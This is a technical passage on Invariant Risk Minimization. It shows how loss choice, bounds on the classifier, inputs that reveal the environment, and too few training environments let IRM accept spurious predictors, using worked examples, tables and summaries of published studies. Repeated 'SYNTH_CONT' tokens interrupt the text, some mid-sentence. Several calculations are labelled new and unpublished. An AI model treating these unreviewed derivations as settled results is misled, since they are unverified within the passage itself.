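| X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | −0.5 | −0.143 | −1 |

Negating both bits negates the means and the labels. As before, this φ fails under square loss because the means differ between environments. It also fails under logistic loss, because the best output at the first input is 3.30 in one environment and 2.48 in the other. But it passes under 0-1 loss, because the more likely label always equals X2 and the classifier that outputs X2 is therefore optimal in both environments.

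Since φ discards nothing, no predictor has a lower 0-1 risk than X2 in either training environment. Exact IRM therefore returns X2, which is also the ERM solution. X2 has an error rate of 10% and 20% in the two training environments and 90% at test, while X1 has an error rate of 25% in training.

The hinge loss leads to the same predictor. The risk of outputting X2 is 1 − b = 2β, which is 0.2 and 0.4 in the two training environments.

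| Predictor | 0-1 risk, training average | 0-1 risk, test | Hinge risk, training average | Hinge risk, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| X1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute loss gives the same numbers as the hinge loss. Under all three losses, the exact IRM solution does worse at test time than a constant predictor.

IRM can still return X2 when X2 is less reliable than X1 in one of the training environments. Suppose β is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. The full input now fails the invariance constraint, because when the bits disagree, the more likely label is X2 in the first environment and X1 in the second. The representation φ(X) = X2 still satisfies the constraint, since X2 is right more often than not in both. The average β is 0.2, which is below α, so IRM returns X2.

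In general, under 0-1 or hinge loss, if α and every training β are below ½, each bit satisfies the invariance constraint on its own. ERM returns whichever bit has the lower average error, and the constraint permits that choice, so exact IRM coincides with ERM however many environments there are. φ(X) = X2 violates the constraint only if X2 is wrong more than half the time in some training environment.

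Restricting w to linear functions does not help, because it only enlarges the set of candidate predictors. Linear IRM therefore returns the ERM predictor here as well. The gradient penalty of IRMv1 does not help with 0-1 loss either. Multiplying an output by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged, so the derivative is zero for every predictor whose output is never zero. With hinge loss, the derivative does not exist at the solution, because outputs of ±1 lie at the kink in the loss.

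The problem in this example is easy to fix, because the constraint can use a different loss from the one that measures performance. If the constraint uses square loss, only X1 and useless representations satisfy it. The outer problem can then minimize the 0-1 loss, and it selects X1, which has a 25% error rate in every environment.

### Logistic loss with a linear classifier

Replacing square loss with logistic loss does not change which representations satisfy the unrestricted constraint. It does change the linear constraint, but linear IRM can still select the wrong predictor. For α = 0.05 and training environments β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, Kamath and colleagues found four odd predictors that satisfy the linear constraint: the constant 0, the invariant predictor 2.944·X1, and two predictors f₊ and f₋ that use X2. The risks below, including those in a test environment with β = 0.9, follow from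 their solutions.

| Predictor | Output at X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | Output at X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.679 | 1.210 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.442 |
| 2.944·X1 | 2.944 | 2.944 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| f₊ | 4.985 | 0.904 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.522 |
| f₋ | 0.904 | 4.985 | 0.522 | 0.472 | 0.119 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

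Unrestricted IRM returns 2.944·X1. Linear IRM returns f₊, which has the lowest training risk of the four but does worse than ERM at test. As under square loss, the failure affects confidence but not accuracy, because f₊ always has the same sign as X1. When both bits are +1, f₊ gives the label +1 a probability of 99.3%, but the true probability at test is 68%.

These solutions have a simple form. Write u for the output when both bits are +1, and v for the output when only X1 is. The linear condition holds for every β exactly when

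> (1 − α)·u/(1 + eᵘ) = α·v/(1 + e⁻ᵛ),

and the same equation holds with u and v exchanged. If u + v = 2·log[(1 − α)/α], the two equations become one. In terms of the weights on X1 and X2, the solutions are

> w₁ = log[(1 − α)/α] and w₂ = a·w₁·tanh(w₂/2).

At α = 0.05 this gives w₁ = 2.944 and w₂ = 0 or ±2.040, so f₊ gives X1 the same weight as the invariant predictor and adds a term in X2. ERM also gives X1 a weight of 2.944, with 1.735 on X2. Under square loss, however, f₊ gave X1 less weight than the invariant predictor did.

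A non-zero w₂ exists only if a·w₁ is greater than 2, which for α below ½ means α below about 0.083. Kamath and colleagues report a slightly lower cutoff, 0.077, for the same kind of failure. Both cutoffs are lower than the one for square loss, where the extra odd solutions exist up to α = 0.146. At α = 0.1, for instance, they exist under square loss but not logistic loss.

The solution IRM selects again depends on how reliable X2 is in training. At α = 0.05, Kamath and colleagues found that f₊ has lower risk than the invariant predictor in environments where β is below 0.25. As under square loss, adding more environments in that range does not make IRM select the invariant predictor.

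The four solutions are all odd, but allowing φ to be any function does not change the result for this training pair. With Lagrange multipliers of about 0.076 and −0.076 on the linear conditions at β = 0 and β = 1, the output of f₊ minimizes the Lagrangian at each of the four inputs separately, so no function that satisfies both conditions has a lower training risk.

### Regression: when the noise changes

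With a real-valued label, square loss can also miss differences between environments. In the Gaussian example from Arjovsky and colleagues, φ(X) = X1 satisfies the invariance condition under square loss even though the variance of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, which makes the predictions much less precise in the second.

Arjovsky and colleagues intended this. Earlier methods of invariant causal prediction select variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, so they would reject X1 here. That would be a mistake for predicting the mean, because the best prediction from X1 is the same at every noise level.

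The difference in noise between the environments matters when a user needs more than the mean. A 90% prediction interval that is correct in the first environment extends 5.2 units either side of X1, but in the second environment it contains the label only about 76% of the time. The 90th percentile of Y given X1 is X1 + 4.05 in one environment and X1 + 5.73 in the other, so the representation X1 fails under pinball loss at that quantile. It passes under absolute loss because the noise is symmetric and the median equals the mean. If the noise still had mean zero but were skewed by different amounts in the two environments, X1 could fail under absolute loss while still passing under square loss. So, unlike with binary labels, passing under square loss does not guarantee passing under the other losses.

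Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, develop a method based on invariant quantiles. They argue that methods based on the mean can miss variables that have little effect on the average outcome but a strong effect in the tails. Their penalty replaces the conditional requirement with an average one, that the quantile errors be uncorrelated with each selected variable in each environment. They acknowledge that this weaker condition can admit spurious solutions. The linear form of IRM has the same weakness. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) tests whether the label exceeds a predicted quantile equally often in each environment, using the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles in its simulations.

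A loss can also compare entire distributions. A scoring rule assigns a score to a predicted distribution and an outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. Used in IRM, such a rule would require the full distribution of Y given φ(X) to agree across environments. This requirement is too strict for the Gaussian example, where even the representation that discards all the input fails because the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other.

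Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, found a related obstacle using a different definition of invariance, under which a prediction is invariant if its risk is constant across environments. In their Gaussian model, one input sets the mean of Y and another sets the size of the noise. If the inputs can change arbitrarily, no strictly proper scoring rule gives the correct predictive distribution constant risk. Some scoring rules can if the changes are restricted. With the logarithmic score, for example, the average logarithm of the noise scale must stay the same.

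### Which losses published analyses assume

Results about IRM carry over from one loss to another only if both losses elicit the same property, such as the mean. Most analyses use losses that elicit the mean. Arjovsky and colleagues equate their definition of invariance with stable conditional means for losses such as squared error and cross-entropy. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), which compares how much data the two methods need, uses squared error for its main results and extends some of them to cross-entropy. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study predictions that people can respond to by changing their own inputs. They require a loss that only the mean minimizes, such as squared error, the Brier score (squared error for a binary label) or log loss.

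*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. Its theorems use square loss for regression but 0-1 loss for classification.

| Analysis | Loss | Property compared |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | square, cross-entropy | mean |
| Kamath and colleagues | square, logistic | mean |
| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* | square, partly cross-entropy | mean |
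| Kühne and colleagues | any loss that only the mean minimizes | mean |
| Ahuja and colleagues | square (regression), 0-1 (classification) | mean, more likely label |
| Fu and Jiang | pinball | chosen quantile |

The loss that measures failure at test time is a separate choice. For example, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) bounds a predictor's test performance in terms of 0-1 risk, but that predictor nearly satisfies a gradient condition on a differentiable loss.

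Ahuja and colleagues use 0-1 loss in the constraint itself. Their simplest example has a stable bit that equals the label, coded 0 or 1, and a spurious bit that matches the label with a probability that varies by environment. A linear classifier that gives the stable bit weight 1 and the spurious bit weight 0.5, with a threshold of 0.75, makes no training errors. The same is true, with a suitable threshold, of any linear classifier whose weight on the stable bit is greater than the absolute value of its weight on the spurious bit. All of these classifiers satisfy the constraint, and adding more environments of the same kind rules none of them out.

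However, this example does not depend on 0-1 loss. With unrestricted w, the full input also passes under square loss, because the mean label given both bits always equals the stable bit. The classifiers also agree on all four possible inputs. They fail only if the spurious feature takes a value outside the training range. For example, if it equals 2 while the stable bit is 0, the classifier above scores 1, which exceeds the threshold, so it predicts the wrong label.

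Another example in the same paper does depend on the loss. The label is the exclusive-or of two stable bits, flipped with a fixed probability q. A spurious bit copies the label with an error rate that varies between environments but stays below q. Ahuja and colleagues use this example to show how invariance leads a model to use the stable bits. Their argument works if invariance means a stable conditional mean, because the mean label given the spurious bit changes with the bit's error rate. Under the 0-1 loss of their theorems, the argument fails when q is below ½. The label is then more likely than not to match the spurious bit in every environment, so predicting the bit's value satisfies the constraint. Exact IRM selects this predictor because it has the lowest error.

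## Scale and bounds on the classifier

So far, the classifier w in linear IRM could be any number. If w must stay within a fixed range, spurious predictors that violate the constraint when w is unrestricted can satisfy it.

### What rescaling changes

In linear IRM, replacing (φ, w) by (cφ, w/c) leaves the predictor unchanged. It also has no effect on the exact constraint, because the same predictors can be built from φ and cφ.

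The scale of φ affects the gradient penalty. Under the square loss, the derivative of Rₑ(w·φ) with respect to w is E[(f(X) − Y)·φ(X)], where f = w·φ. Replacing φ by cφ and w by w/c leaves f unchanged but multiplies the derivative by c and the squared penalty by c². For example, the ERM predictor for α = 0.25 and training β of 0.1 and 0.2 has derivatives of about −0.042 and +0.042 at w = 1. Making φ ten times smaller and setting w = 10 makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that an optimizer could remove the penalty this way, which is why IRMv1 fixes w at 1.

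Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, examined a counterexample from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* in which the IRMv1 penalty is arbitrarily small for a non-invariant representation. The small penalty is a fault of the IRMv1 surrogate, not of the exact problem. Khezeli and colleagues found that some directions in the representation's feature space have a much smaller second moment than others, and proposed a penalty equal to the excess risk of w, which does not change under rescaling.

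### A bounded classifier accepts the spurious bit

Scale matters in the exact problem once w is bounded. The following example is a new, unpublished calculation. It uses a scalar w between −1 and 1, the square loss, and the environments in which linear IRM worked (α = 0.25, training β of 0.1 and 0.2, and test β of 0.9).

Take φ(X) = 0.6·X2. The risk of w·φ in an environment where X2 has correlation b with the label is

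> ½(1 − 1.2·b·w + 0.36·w²),

which is lowest at w = b/0.6. That is 1.33 in the first training environment and 1 in the second. Within the allowed range, w = 1 is therefore optimal in both, and the predictor 0.6·X2 counts as invariant. Its risk is 0.20 and 0.32 in the two training environments, an average of 0.26, compared with 0.375 for the invariant predictor 0.5·X1. At test its risk is 1.16, more than twice that of a constant prediction.

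φ passes the invariance test only because the bound makes the same w optimal in both environments. Without the bound, the optimum would be w = 1.33 in the first environment and w = 1 in the second.

### The general condition

Suppose w can range from −B to B. If the shared optimal w lies strictly inside this range, the derivative of the risk is zero there in every environment, and f = w·φ satisfies the usual condition E[f²] = E[fY]. If w = B, the risk only has to be falling or flat as w reaches B, so E[(f − Y)·φ] ≤ 0. Multiplying by B gives

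> E[fY] ≥ E[f²] in every training environment.

The case w = −B gives the same inequality. Conversely, if f satisfies the inequality, we can write f = Bφ with φ = f/B, and w = B is then optimal in every environment. A predictor therefore satisfies the IRM constraint exactly when it satisfies the inequality.

Changing the bound B on |w| does not change which predictors exact IRM admits. A bound of 1,000 admits the same ones as a bound of 1, because the representation φ can be scaled down until the bound binds. An upper limit on the size of φ does not prevent this, but a lower limit does. If E[φ²] is at least 1 in every training environment, then under squared loss the best w for a label of ±1 never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a bound of 1 has no effect.

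In linear IRM, no rescaling of the output may lower the risk. If w is bounded, the constraint requires only that shrinking the output not lower the risk, so it still excludes overconfident predictors but accepts underconfident ones. For a positive multiple k·X2, it requires only that k be at most b in every training environment, so the largest multiple that passes is 0.6·X2.

### What the bounded problem returns

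The predictor 0.6·X2 passes, but other predictors that pass have lower training risk, so it is not the solution. ERM narrowly fails because it is slightly overconfident at β = 0.2, but multiplying its output by 0.922 makes it pass. The exact solution over all functions of the two bits is close to this scaled-down ERM predictor.

| Predictor | Average training risk | Test risk | Passes, w unbounded | Passes, w bounded |
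|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.291·X1 + 0.598·X2 | 0.218 | 0.985 | no | no |
| Bounded solution: 0.276·X1 + 0.547·X2 | 0.220 | 0.927 | no | yes |
| 0.6·X2 | 0.260 | 1.160 | no | yes |
| 0.5·X1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | yes | yes |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

The bounded solution always has the sign of X2, so like ERM it predicts the wrong label 90% of the time at test.

In the earlier example with α = 0.1, where linear IRM returned f₊, the ERM predictor needs to shrink by only about 0.2% to satisfy the constraint. The bounded problem then returns almost exactly the ERM predictor, with a test risk of about 0.30. This is lower than the 0.382 of f₊, but only because the bound makes the constraint nearly irrelevant.

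When w is bounded, adding environments removes some candidates. A training environment with β of ½ or more rules out every positive multiple of X2, but predictors that mix the two bits remain. For example, 0.45·X1 + 0.03·X2 passes at every β from 0 to 1. At an average training β of 0.15, its risk is 0.360, lower than the 0.375 for 0.5·X1.

Such a mixture is almost always available. Reducing the weight on X1 by a small δ from its best value a raises the risk by only δ²/2 but creates slack proportional to δ in every environment's inequality. That slack allows a weight on X2 also proportional to δ, which lowers training risk by an amount proportional to δ if X2 is informative on average. So if X1 is informative but noisy, the bounded problem returns the invariant predictor only when the average training β is exactly ½, however many environments there are.

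### Bounds on the output

Another restriction allows any function w whose output lies between −B and B. The size of the bound now matters, because φ cannot rescale the output. The best output for each value of φ(X) is the conditional mean, or the nearer end of the range if the mean lies outside it. Two environments with different means therefore share an optimal output if both means lie beyond the same end of the range.

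In the same environments, with B = 0.6, the means of 0.8 and 0.6 at X2 = +1 both lead to an output of 0.6. Checking every way of merging the four inputs shows that the exact solution is then 0.6·X2, which has a test risk of 1.16. With B = 0.8, keeping only X2 fails IRM's constraint, but a representation that separates the two cases where the bits agree and merges the two where they disagree satisfies it. The solution is 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X2, with a test risk of 0.716. IRM returns 0.5·X1 only when B exceeds 0.846, the smaller of the two mean labels when both bits are +1. A sufficiently loose bound on the output is therefore harmless, but a bound on a scalar w is never harmless, however loose it is.

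### Bounded classifiers in IRM games

Bounds also appear in published methods. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) recasts IRM's constraint as a game in which each environment has its own classifier and the predictor uses their average. At a Nash equilibrium, changing any one environment's classifier alone would not lower that environment's risk.

"Invariant Risk Minimization Games" proves that the equilibrium predictors are exactly the invariant ones if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. If some classifier w′ had lower risk than the average in one environment, that environment's own classifier could be changed enough to make the average equal w′, so the original average would not be an equilibrium. A bound on the classifiers can make that change impossible.

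In the two-bit environments, suppose φ(X) = X2 and each environment chooses a weight between −1 and 1. The first environment's risk is lowest when the average weight is 0.8, and the second's when it is 0.6. Without the bounds there is no equilibrium, because no average minimizes both risks. With them, weights of 1 for the first environment and 0.2 for the second form an equilibrium, because their average of 0.6 is best for the second environment and the first cannot raise its weight any further. The resulting predictor is again 0.6·X2.

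This does not contradict the paper's theorems. For bounded linear classifiers, Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but their guarantee that it is invariant applies only if every weight lies strictly inside the bounds. Here one weight is at its limit.

They also prove that, if φ is invertible, fixing it to the identity so that the classifiers receive the raw input loses no invariant predictors. In the two-bit environments φ has to discard X2, so the theorem does not apply, and with unbounded classifiers the game on the raw input has no equilibrium. In the paper's experiments with this version on colored images of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75% as the environments' classifiers adjusted their reliance on color in turn. The researchers stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, when the model relied less on color. On Colored-MNIST, the method reached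 59.9% test accuracy, against 10.5% for ERM. The stopping rule probably accounts for part of that result, since the equivalence theorem applies to equilibria and not to the phases of an oscillation.

*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) uses the bound deliberately. Two environments each choose a bounded weight for every feature, and the predictor uses the sum of the two weights. If a feature is uncorrelated with all the others and its best coefficient differs between the environments, the equilibrium coefficient is whichever of the two is closer to zero when they have the same sign, and zero when their signs differ. Applied to X2 alone, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, this rule also gives 0.6·X2.

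The paper acknowledges that these predictors may not be exactly invariant. It guarantees that they are closer to the ideal predictor than ERM is, under assumptions that include uncorrelated spurious features. The guarantee does not apply here because the two bits are correlated with each other. A direct calculation with both bits as input gives the equilibrium 0.295·X1 + 0.511·X2. Its test risk is 0.875, which is better than ERM's 0.985 but still worse than that of a constant predictor.

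The rule works well when the spurious feature is nearly useless in one training environment. In a two-feature regression where the ideal weights were (1, 0), the bounded game gave (0.95, 0.05), compared with (0.63, 0.44) for IRMv1 and (0.34, 0.67) for ERM. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other, so the spurious feature added little in the low-noise environment.

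### When no best classifier exists

Although a bound makes the constraint too permissive, removing it can make the constraint too strict, because an optimal classifier may not exist. Suppose X1 always equals the label (α = 0) and the loss is logistic. The risk of w·X1 is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which keeps falling as w grows. No finite w is therefore optimal in any environment, so the literal definition excludes X1 even though it predicts the label perfectly in all of them.

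Unrestricted IRM then returns a useless predictor. If a representation reveals the label with certainty at some value, no classifier on top of it minimizes the risk. Keeping only X2 also fails, because its reliability varies across environments. The remaining representations carry no information about the label, so the solution is the constant 0, with a risk of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Adding a tiny amount of noise reverses this result.

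| α | Solution of unrestricted IRM | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20·X1 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 4.60·X1 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 6.91·X1 | 0.008 |
| 0 | constant 0 | 0.693 |

Square loss avoids the problem because its best output at α = 0 is X1. But the case is not unusual for classifiers trained with logistic loss. In the cow and camel example, for instance, the animal's shape is supposed to determine the label.

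The ε-optimal definition of Kamath and colleagues, mentioned earlier, repairs this. Written out, it is

> φ is invariant if, for every ε > 0, there is a w such that Rₑ(w∘φ) ≤ inf Rₑ(w̄∘φ) + ε in every environment e,

where the infimum, the greatest lower bound on the risk, is over all classifiers w̄. The choice of w may depend on ε. For X1 at α = 0 the infimum is 0, and w·X1 comes within ε of it once w is at least −log(e^ε − 1), which is 4.60 for ε = 0.01 and 6.91 for ε = 0.001. X1 therefore passes. The outer minimization has no exact solution either, but its risk can come as close to zero as desired.

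Bounding w would also guarantee that a minimizer exists, but it would again admit spurious predictors. With training β of 0.1 and 0.2, logistic loss and |w| ≤ 1, t·X2 satisfies the invariance constraint for any t from 0 to 1.39. The upper limit is the optimal output for X2 = +1 in the environment with β = 0.2, where X2 is less predictive.

A minimizer may not exist under square loss either. A class of classifiers may contain functions arbitrarily close to the conditional mean but not the mean itself, as can happen with functions built from a Gaussian kernel. Kamath and colleagues suggest adding the limits of such functions to the class.

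The repaired definition has to hold for every ε, however small. If ε were fixed at about 0.01, the predictor 1.75·X2 would be close enough to optimal in both training environments, and the spurious bit would count as invariant.

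## Training environments that hide the spurious feature

The failures so far came from the class of classifiers, the loss or a bound. Those causes are absent here. The classifier w can be any function, and the loss is the square or logistic loss, so simultaneous optimality means that the mean label given φ(X) is the same in every training environment. A representation can meet this condition exactly in training and still fail elsewhere. This happens when the input reveals its environment, because the environments may then share no values of φ(X) at which to compare mean labels. It also happens when the training environments are too few or too similar to expose differences in how the spurious feature relates to the label.

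### When the input reveals the environment

Exact IRM requires the mean of Y given φ(X) to agree across environments only at values of φ(X) that the environments share. A representation that encodes the environment has no shared values, so it satisfies this requirement no matter what else it contains.

This example is a new, unpublished calculation. It uses the two-bit environments in which IRM worked (α = 0.25, training β of 0.1 and 0.2) and adds a third input T that identifies the environment, with T = 1 in the first and T = 2 in the second. If φ(X) is the full input (X1, X2, T), the classifier can use the best predictor for the first environment when T = 1 and the best predictor for the second when T = 2, so it is optimal in both.

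| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9, T = 1 | Risk at β = 0.9, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM with T | 0.161 | 0.264 | 1.181 | 0.834 |
| ERM without T | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 0.5·X1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

No function of the three inputs has a lower training risk, so exact IRM returns this predictor. ERM does too if it also receives T. The predictor's output always has the sign of X2, which is wrong 90% of the time at test time. If T takes a third value at test time, the training data do not determine the output.

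Linear IRM and IRMv1 accept the same predictor because it is already optimal within each environment, so no rescaling improves it and the gradient penalty is zero. Adding environments does not help either if T identifies each one, because every new environment gets its own predictor.

The full input satisfies the exact constraint only because T is perfect. If T were wrong once in a million examples, both environments would produce all eight inputs, the means would differ between environments, and the full input would violate the constraint, though only slightly. Even if T is wrong 1% of the time, a classifier that treats T as always correct comes within about 0.0002 of the lowest possible risk in each environment, so a method that tolerates small violations would probably accept it.

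Arjovsky and colleagues discussed environments whose inputs do not overlap, and suggested that a classifier with a simple structure, such as a linear one, might still carry over from one region to another. A simple w does not help here unless φ is also restricted, because φ can otherwise compute the prediction itself, leaving w to multiply by 1.

Real inputs often carry this kind of information. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* cites a study in which models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on factors such as the source of the image. If each hospital is an environment, a network that can identify the hospital has something close to T.

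### Colored digits from recognizable environments

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, argued that deep networks use this loophole. In the extreme case where one environment contains only cows and the other only camels, a representation that encodes the environment also predicts every training label, so it solves the exact IRM problem.

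CMNIST+ tests a milder case. It is a variant of Colored-MNIST with three colors and different class proportions in the two training environments. The label is 1 for digits 0–4 and 0 for digits 5–9, with a random 25% of labels flipped, as in Colored-MNIST.

| Environment | Share with label 1 | Usual color for label 1 | Usual color for label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 90% | green | red |
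| Second training | 10% | blue | red |
| Test | 50% | red | green or blue |

In training, the usual color appears with probability ρ, and the other two colors split the rest equally. At ρ = 0.9, 94% of green digits come from the first environment, so a model can guess the environment from the color and output that environment's more common label. Guo and colleagues calculated that this shortcut is right 88.3% of the time in training but only 35% of the time at test. Using the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in training. At ρ = 0.7, the shortcut's training accuracy is 74.8%, just below that of the shape, so they expected IRM to fail at larger values of ρ.

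They trained a convolutional network, chose each model by its validation loss on the training environments, and averaged test accuracy over ten runs. "IRM" here means IRMv1.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

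IRM does much better than ERM throughout, but its accuracy falls as the colors become more revealing. It stays above 35%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the network still partly using shape. On the original Colored-MNIST, the two training environments have the same class proportions and similar colors, so a network can hardly tell them apart. As the researchers gradually moved the training data from that dataset towards CMNIST+, IRM's accuracy dropped.

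"Matching" in the table is their proposed fix. It adds a penalty that pushes φ(X) towards the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. A representation that encodes the environment violates this condition badly. The version shown trains a second network to predict the environment from φ(X) and the label, and trains φ to make that prediction fail. Another version, based on a statistical distance between the distributions, gave slightly lower accuracy. Neither improved on plain IRM at ρ = 0.9. Arjovsky and colleagues had also pointed out that matching fails if the mix of digits changes between environments, which IRM allows.

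These results are evidence about IRMv1. We can learn less about the exact problem from them than from the argument behind them, because every color occurs in both training environments and the exact constraint therefore still applies to color. At ρ = 0.9, a green digit has label 1 with probability 99.4% in the first environment and 10% in the second, so an exact solver would reject the shortcut.

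IRM's constraint would also reject the digit's shape. The recipe for CMNIST+ assigns each image to an environment according to its label, so the probability of the label given the shape differs between environments. By Bayes's rule, a digit from 0 to 4 has label 1 with probability 96% in the first environment and 25% in the second. The distribution of shapes given the label, which matching compares, stays fixed. With such different class proportions, matching and IRM's constraint cannot both hold exactly unless φ(X) determines the label.

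Balancing the classes within each environment would repair this, but when Guo and colleagues tried it by oversampling the rarer label, it did not help. The formulas for the balanced data suggest a reason they do not give. No input reveals the environment in these data, but a red digit has label 1 with probability 5.3% in both environments, and a digit that is not red has label 1 with probability 90.5% in both. The spurious representation "red or not red" therefore satisfies the exact constraint, although its relation to the label reverses at test. It predicts the label with 92.5% accuracy in training and 20% at test.

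### Fewer environments than spurious dimensions

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, shows that such agreement is unavoidable when spurious features are numerous and environments few. The label Y is +1 or −1, with the same class proportions everywhere. Given the label, the features follow normal distributions:

C has mean Y·μ and variance σ² in each direction, in every environment. S has mean Y·μₑ and variance σₑ² in each direction, in environment e.

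C contains the invariant features and S contains the d spurious features. The input X is a linear function of C and S that loses no information, and φ must be linear. There are k training environments, with unlimited data in each.

Consider a representation that keeps a single combination of the spurious features, t = p·S, where p is a direction of length 1. Given the label, t has mean Y·(p·μₑ) and variance σₑ². Bayes's rule then gives the log-odds of the label as

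> log[P(Y = +1 | t) / P(Y = −1 | t)] = 2·(p·μₑ/σₑ²)·t + a constant that depends only on the class proportions.

The log-odds are the same function of t in every training environment if

> p·μₑ = κ·σₑ² for every training environment e, with a single number κ.

These are k linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d entries of p, plus κ). If k is at most d and the means μₑ are linearly independent, the equations have a solution with κ ≠ 0. The feature t is then informative, wholly spurious, and invariant across the training environments. Since the log-odds are linear in t, the best linear classifier is also the best of all classifiers, so restricting w does not cause this failure.

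Adding t to C lowers the risk and still satisfies the constraint. The paper concludes that the solution always relies on spurious features when k ≤ d and the means are linearly independent.

Suppose all variances are 1, both labels are equally likely, and the single invariant feature has mean Y. Let there be two spurious features, with μₑ = (3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second. The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 gives p·μₑ = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 in both environments, compared with 1 for the invariant feature.

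| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error at test, μₑ = (−3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| t | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| C and t | 0.1% | 99.0% |

Exact IRM with linear φ and ERM on the pooled data both return the last predictor, so IRM gains nothing from keeping the environments separate. ERM returns it because only the difference between the two spurious features distinguishes the environments, and that difference carries no information about the label once the data are pooled.

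The pair (t, Y) has exactly the same joint distribution in both environments, so even a stricter test of invariance that compared whole distributions instead of just means would accept t. In the failure of linear classifiers on two bits, by contrast, the data did contain evidence of non-invariance, but the linear condition could not detect it, however many environments were added. Here a suitable third environment is enough to rule out t. If its spurious means are (2, 1), then p·μₑ is 2.12 there, t fails, and no other spurious direction passes. But means of (2, 2) would change nothing, because p·μₑ is again 2.83, and the same is true of any number of environments with means on the line through (3, 1) and (1, 3).

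How the training environments differ matters as well as how many there are. Grunenwald and colleagues explicitly assume that spurious correlations vary across the training environments, and they built their text datasets to satisfy this assumption by varying the strength of each shortcut. Researchers can do this only if they know the shortcuts in advance.

With many spurious dimensions, t can remain very informative even when there are many training environments. Suppose the spurious means of the k environments all have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, and all variances are 1. The best direction then gives p·μₑ = 10/√k. While k is below 100, t alone has a lower training error than an invariant feature with mean 1. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a general version of this comparison, so the invariant predictor can have a much higher training error than one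 that ignores the invariant features.

### How many environments are enough

For k > d, the same paper proves that, under "mild non-degeneracy conditions", a linear φ that passes with a nonzero classifier cannot depend on S. It concludes that exact IRM returns the best invariant predictor if and only if k > d.

If the spurious variances are all equal, this threshold is correct, provided that no spurious mean lies in the flat surface (a line, a plane and so on) through the others. If the variances differ, the threshold is too low by one, as a new, unpublished example shows. The example has two environments, one invariant feature C with mean Y and variance 1, and one spurious feature S. S has mean 3Y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 4Y and variance 2 in the second. Let φ(X) = 2C + S.

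| Environment | Mean of φ(X) given Y | Variance of φ(X) given Y | Error of φ(X) | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 5Y | 5 | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Second training | 6Y | 6 | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| Test: S has mean −3Y, variance 1 | −Y | 5 | 67% | 15.9% |

The mean and variance of φ(X) have the same ratio in both training environments, so with equally likely labels the log-odds are 2·φ(X) in both, and φ satisfies the invariance constraint. Exact IRM cannot return the predictor based on C, because the predictor based on φ has lower risk. The derivation above does not cover this case because it includes only spurious features, whereas here the invariant feature supplies the missing degree of freedom.

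The example does not contradict the theorem because it violates one of the theorem's non-degeneracy conditions, which concerns the variances. But with exactly d + 1 environments, no choice of means and variances satisfies that condition, so it is not a mild assumption in that case. The proof does work with d + 2 or more environments.

In practice the difference of one matters little. The paper's experiment had three invariant and six spurious features, and IRM with a penalty was run five times. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones almost 100%. With up to six environments, IRM generally behaved like ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed. It occasionally succeeded at six, perhaps because the better-scoring spurious solution was hard to find by optimization. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant predictor. Training was unstable and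 could collapse to ERM unless the penalty weight and learning rate were tuned carefully.

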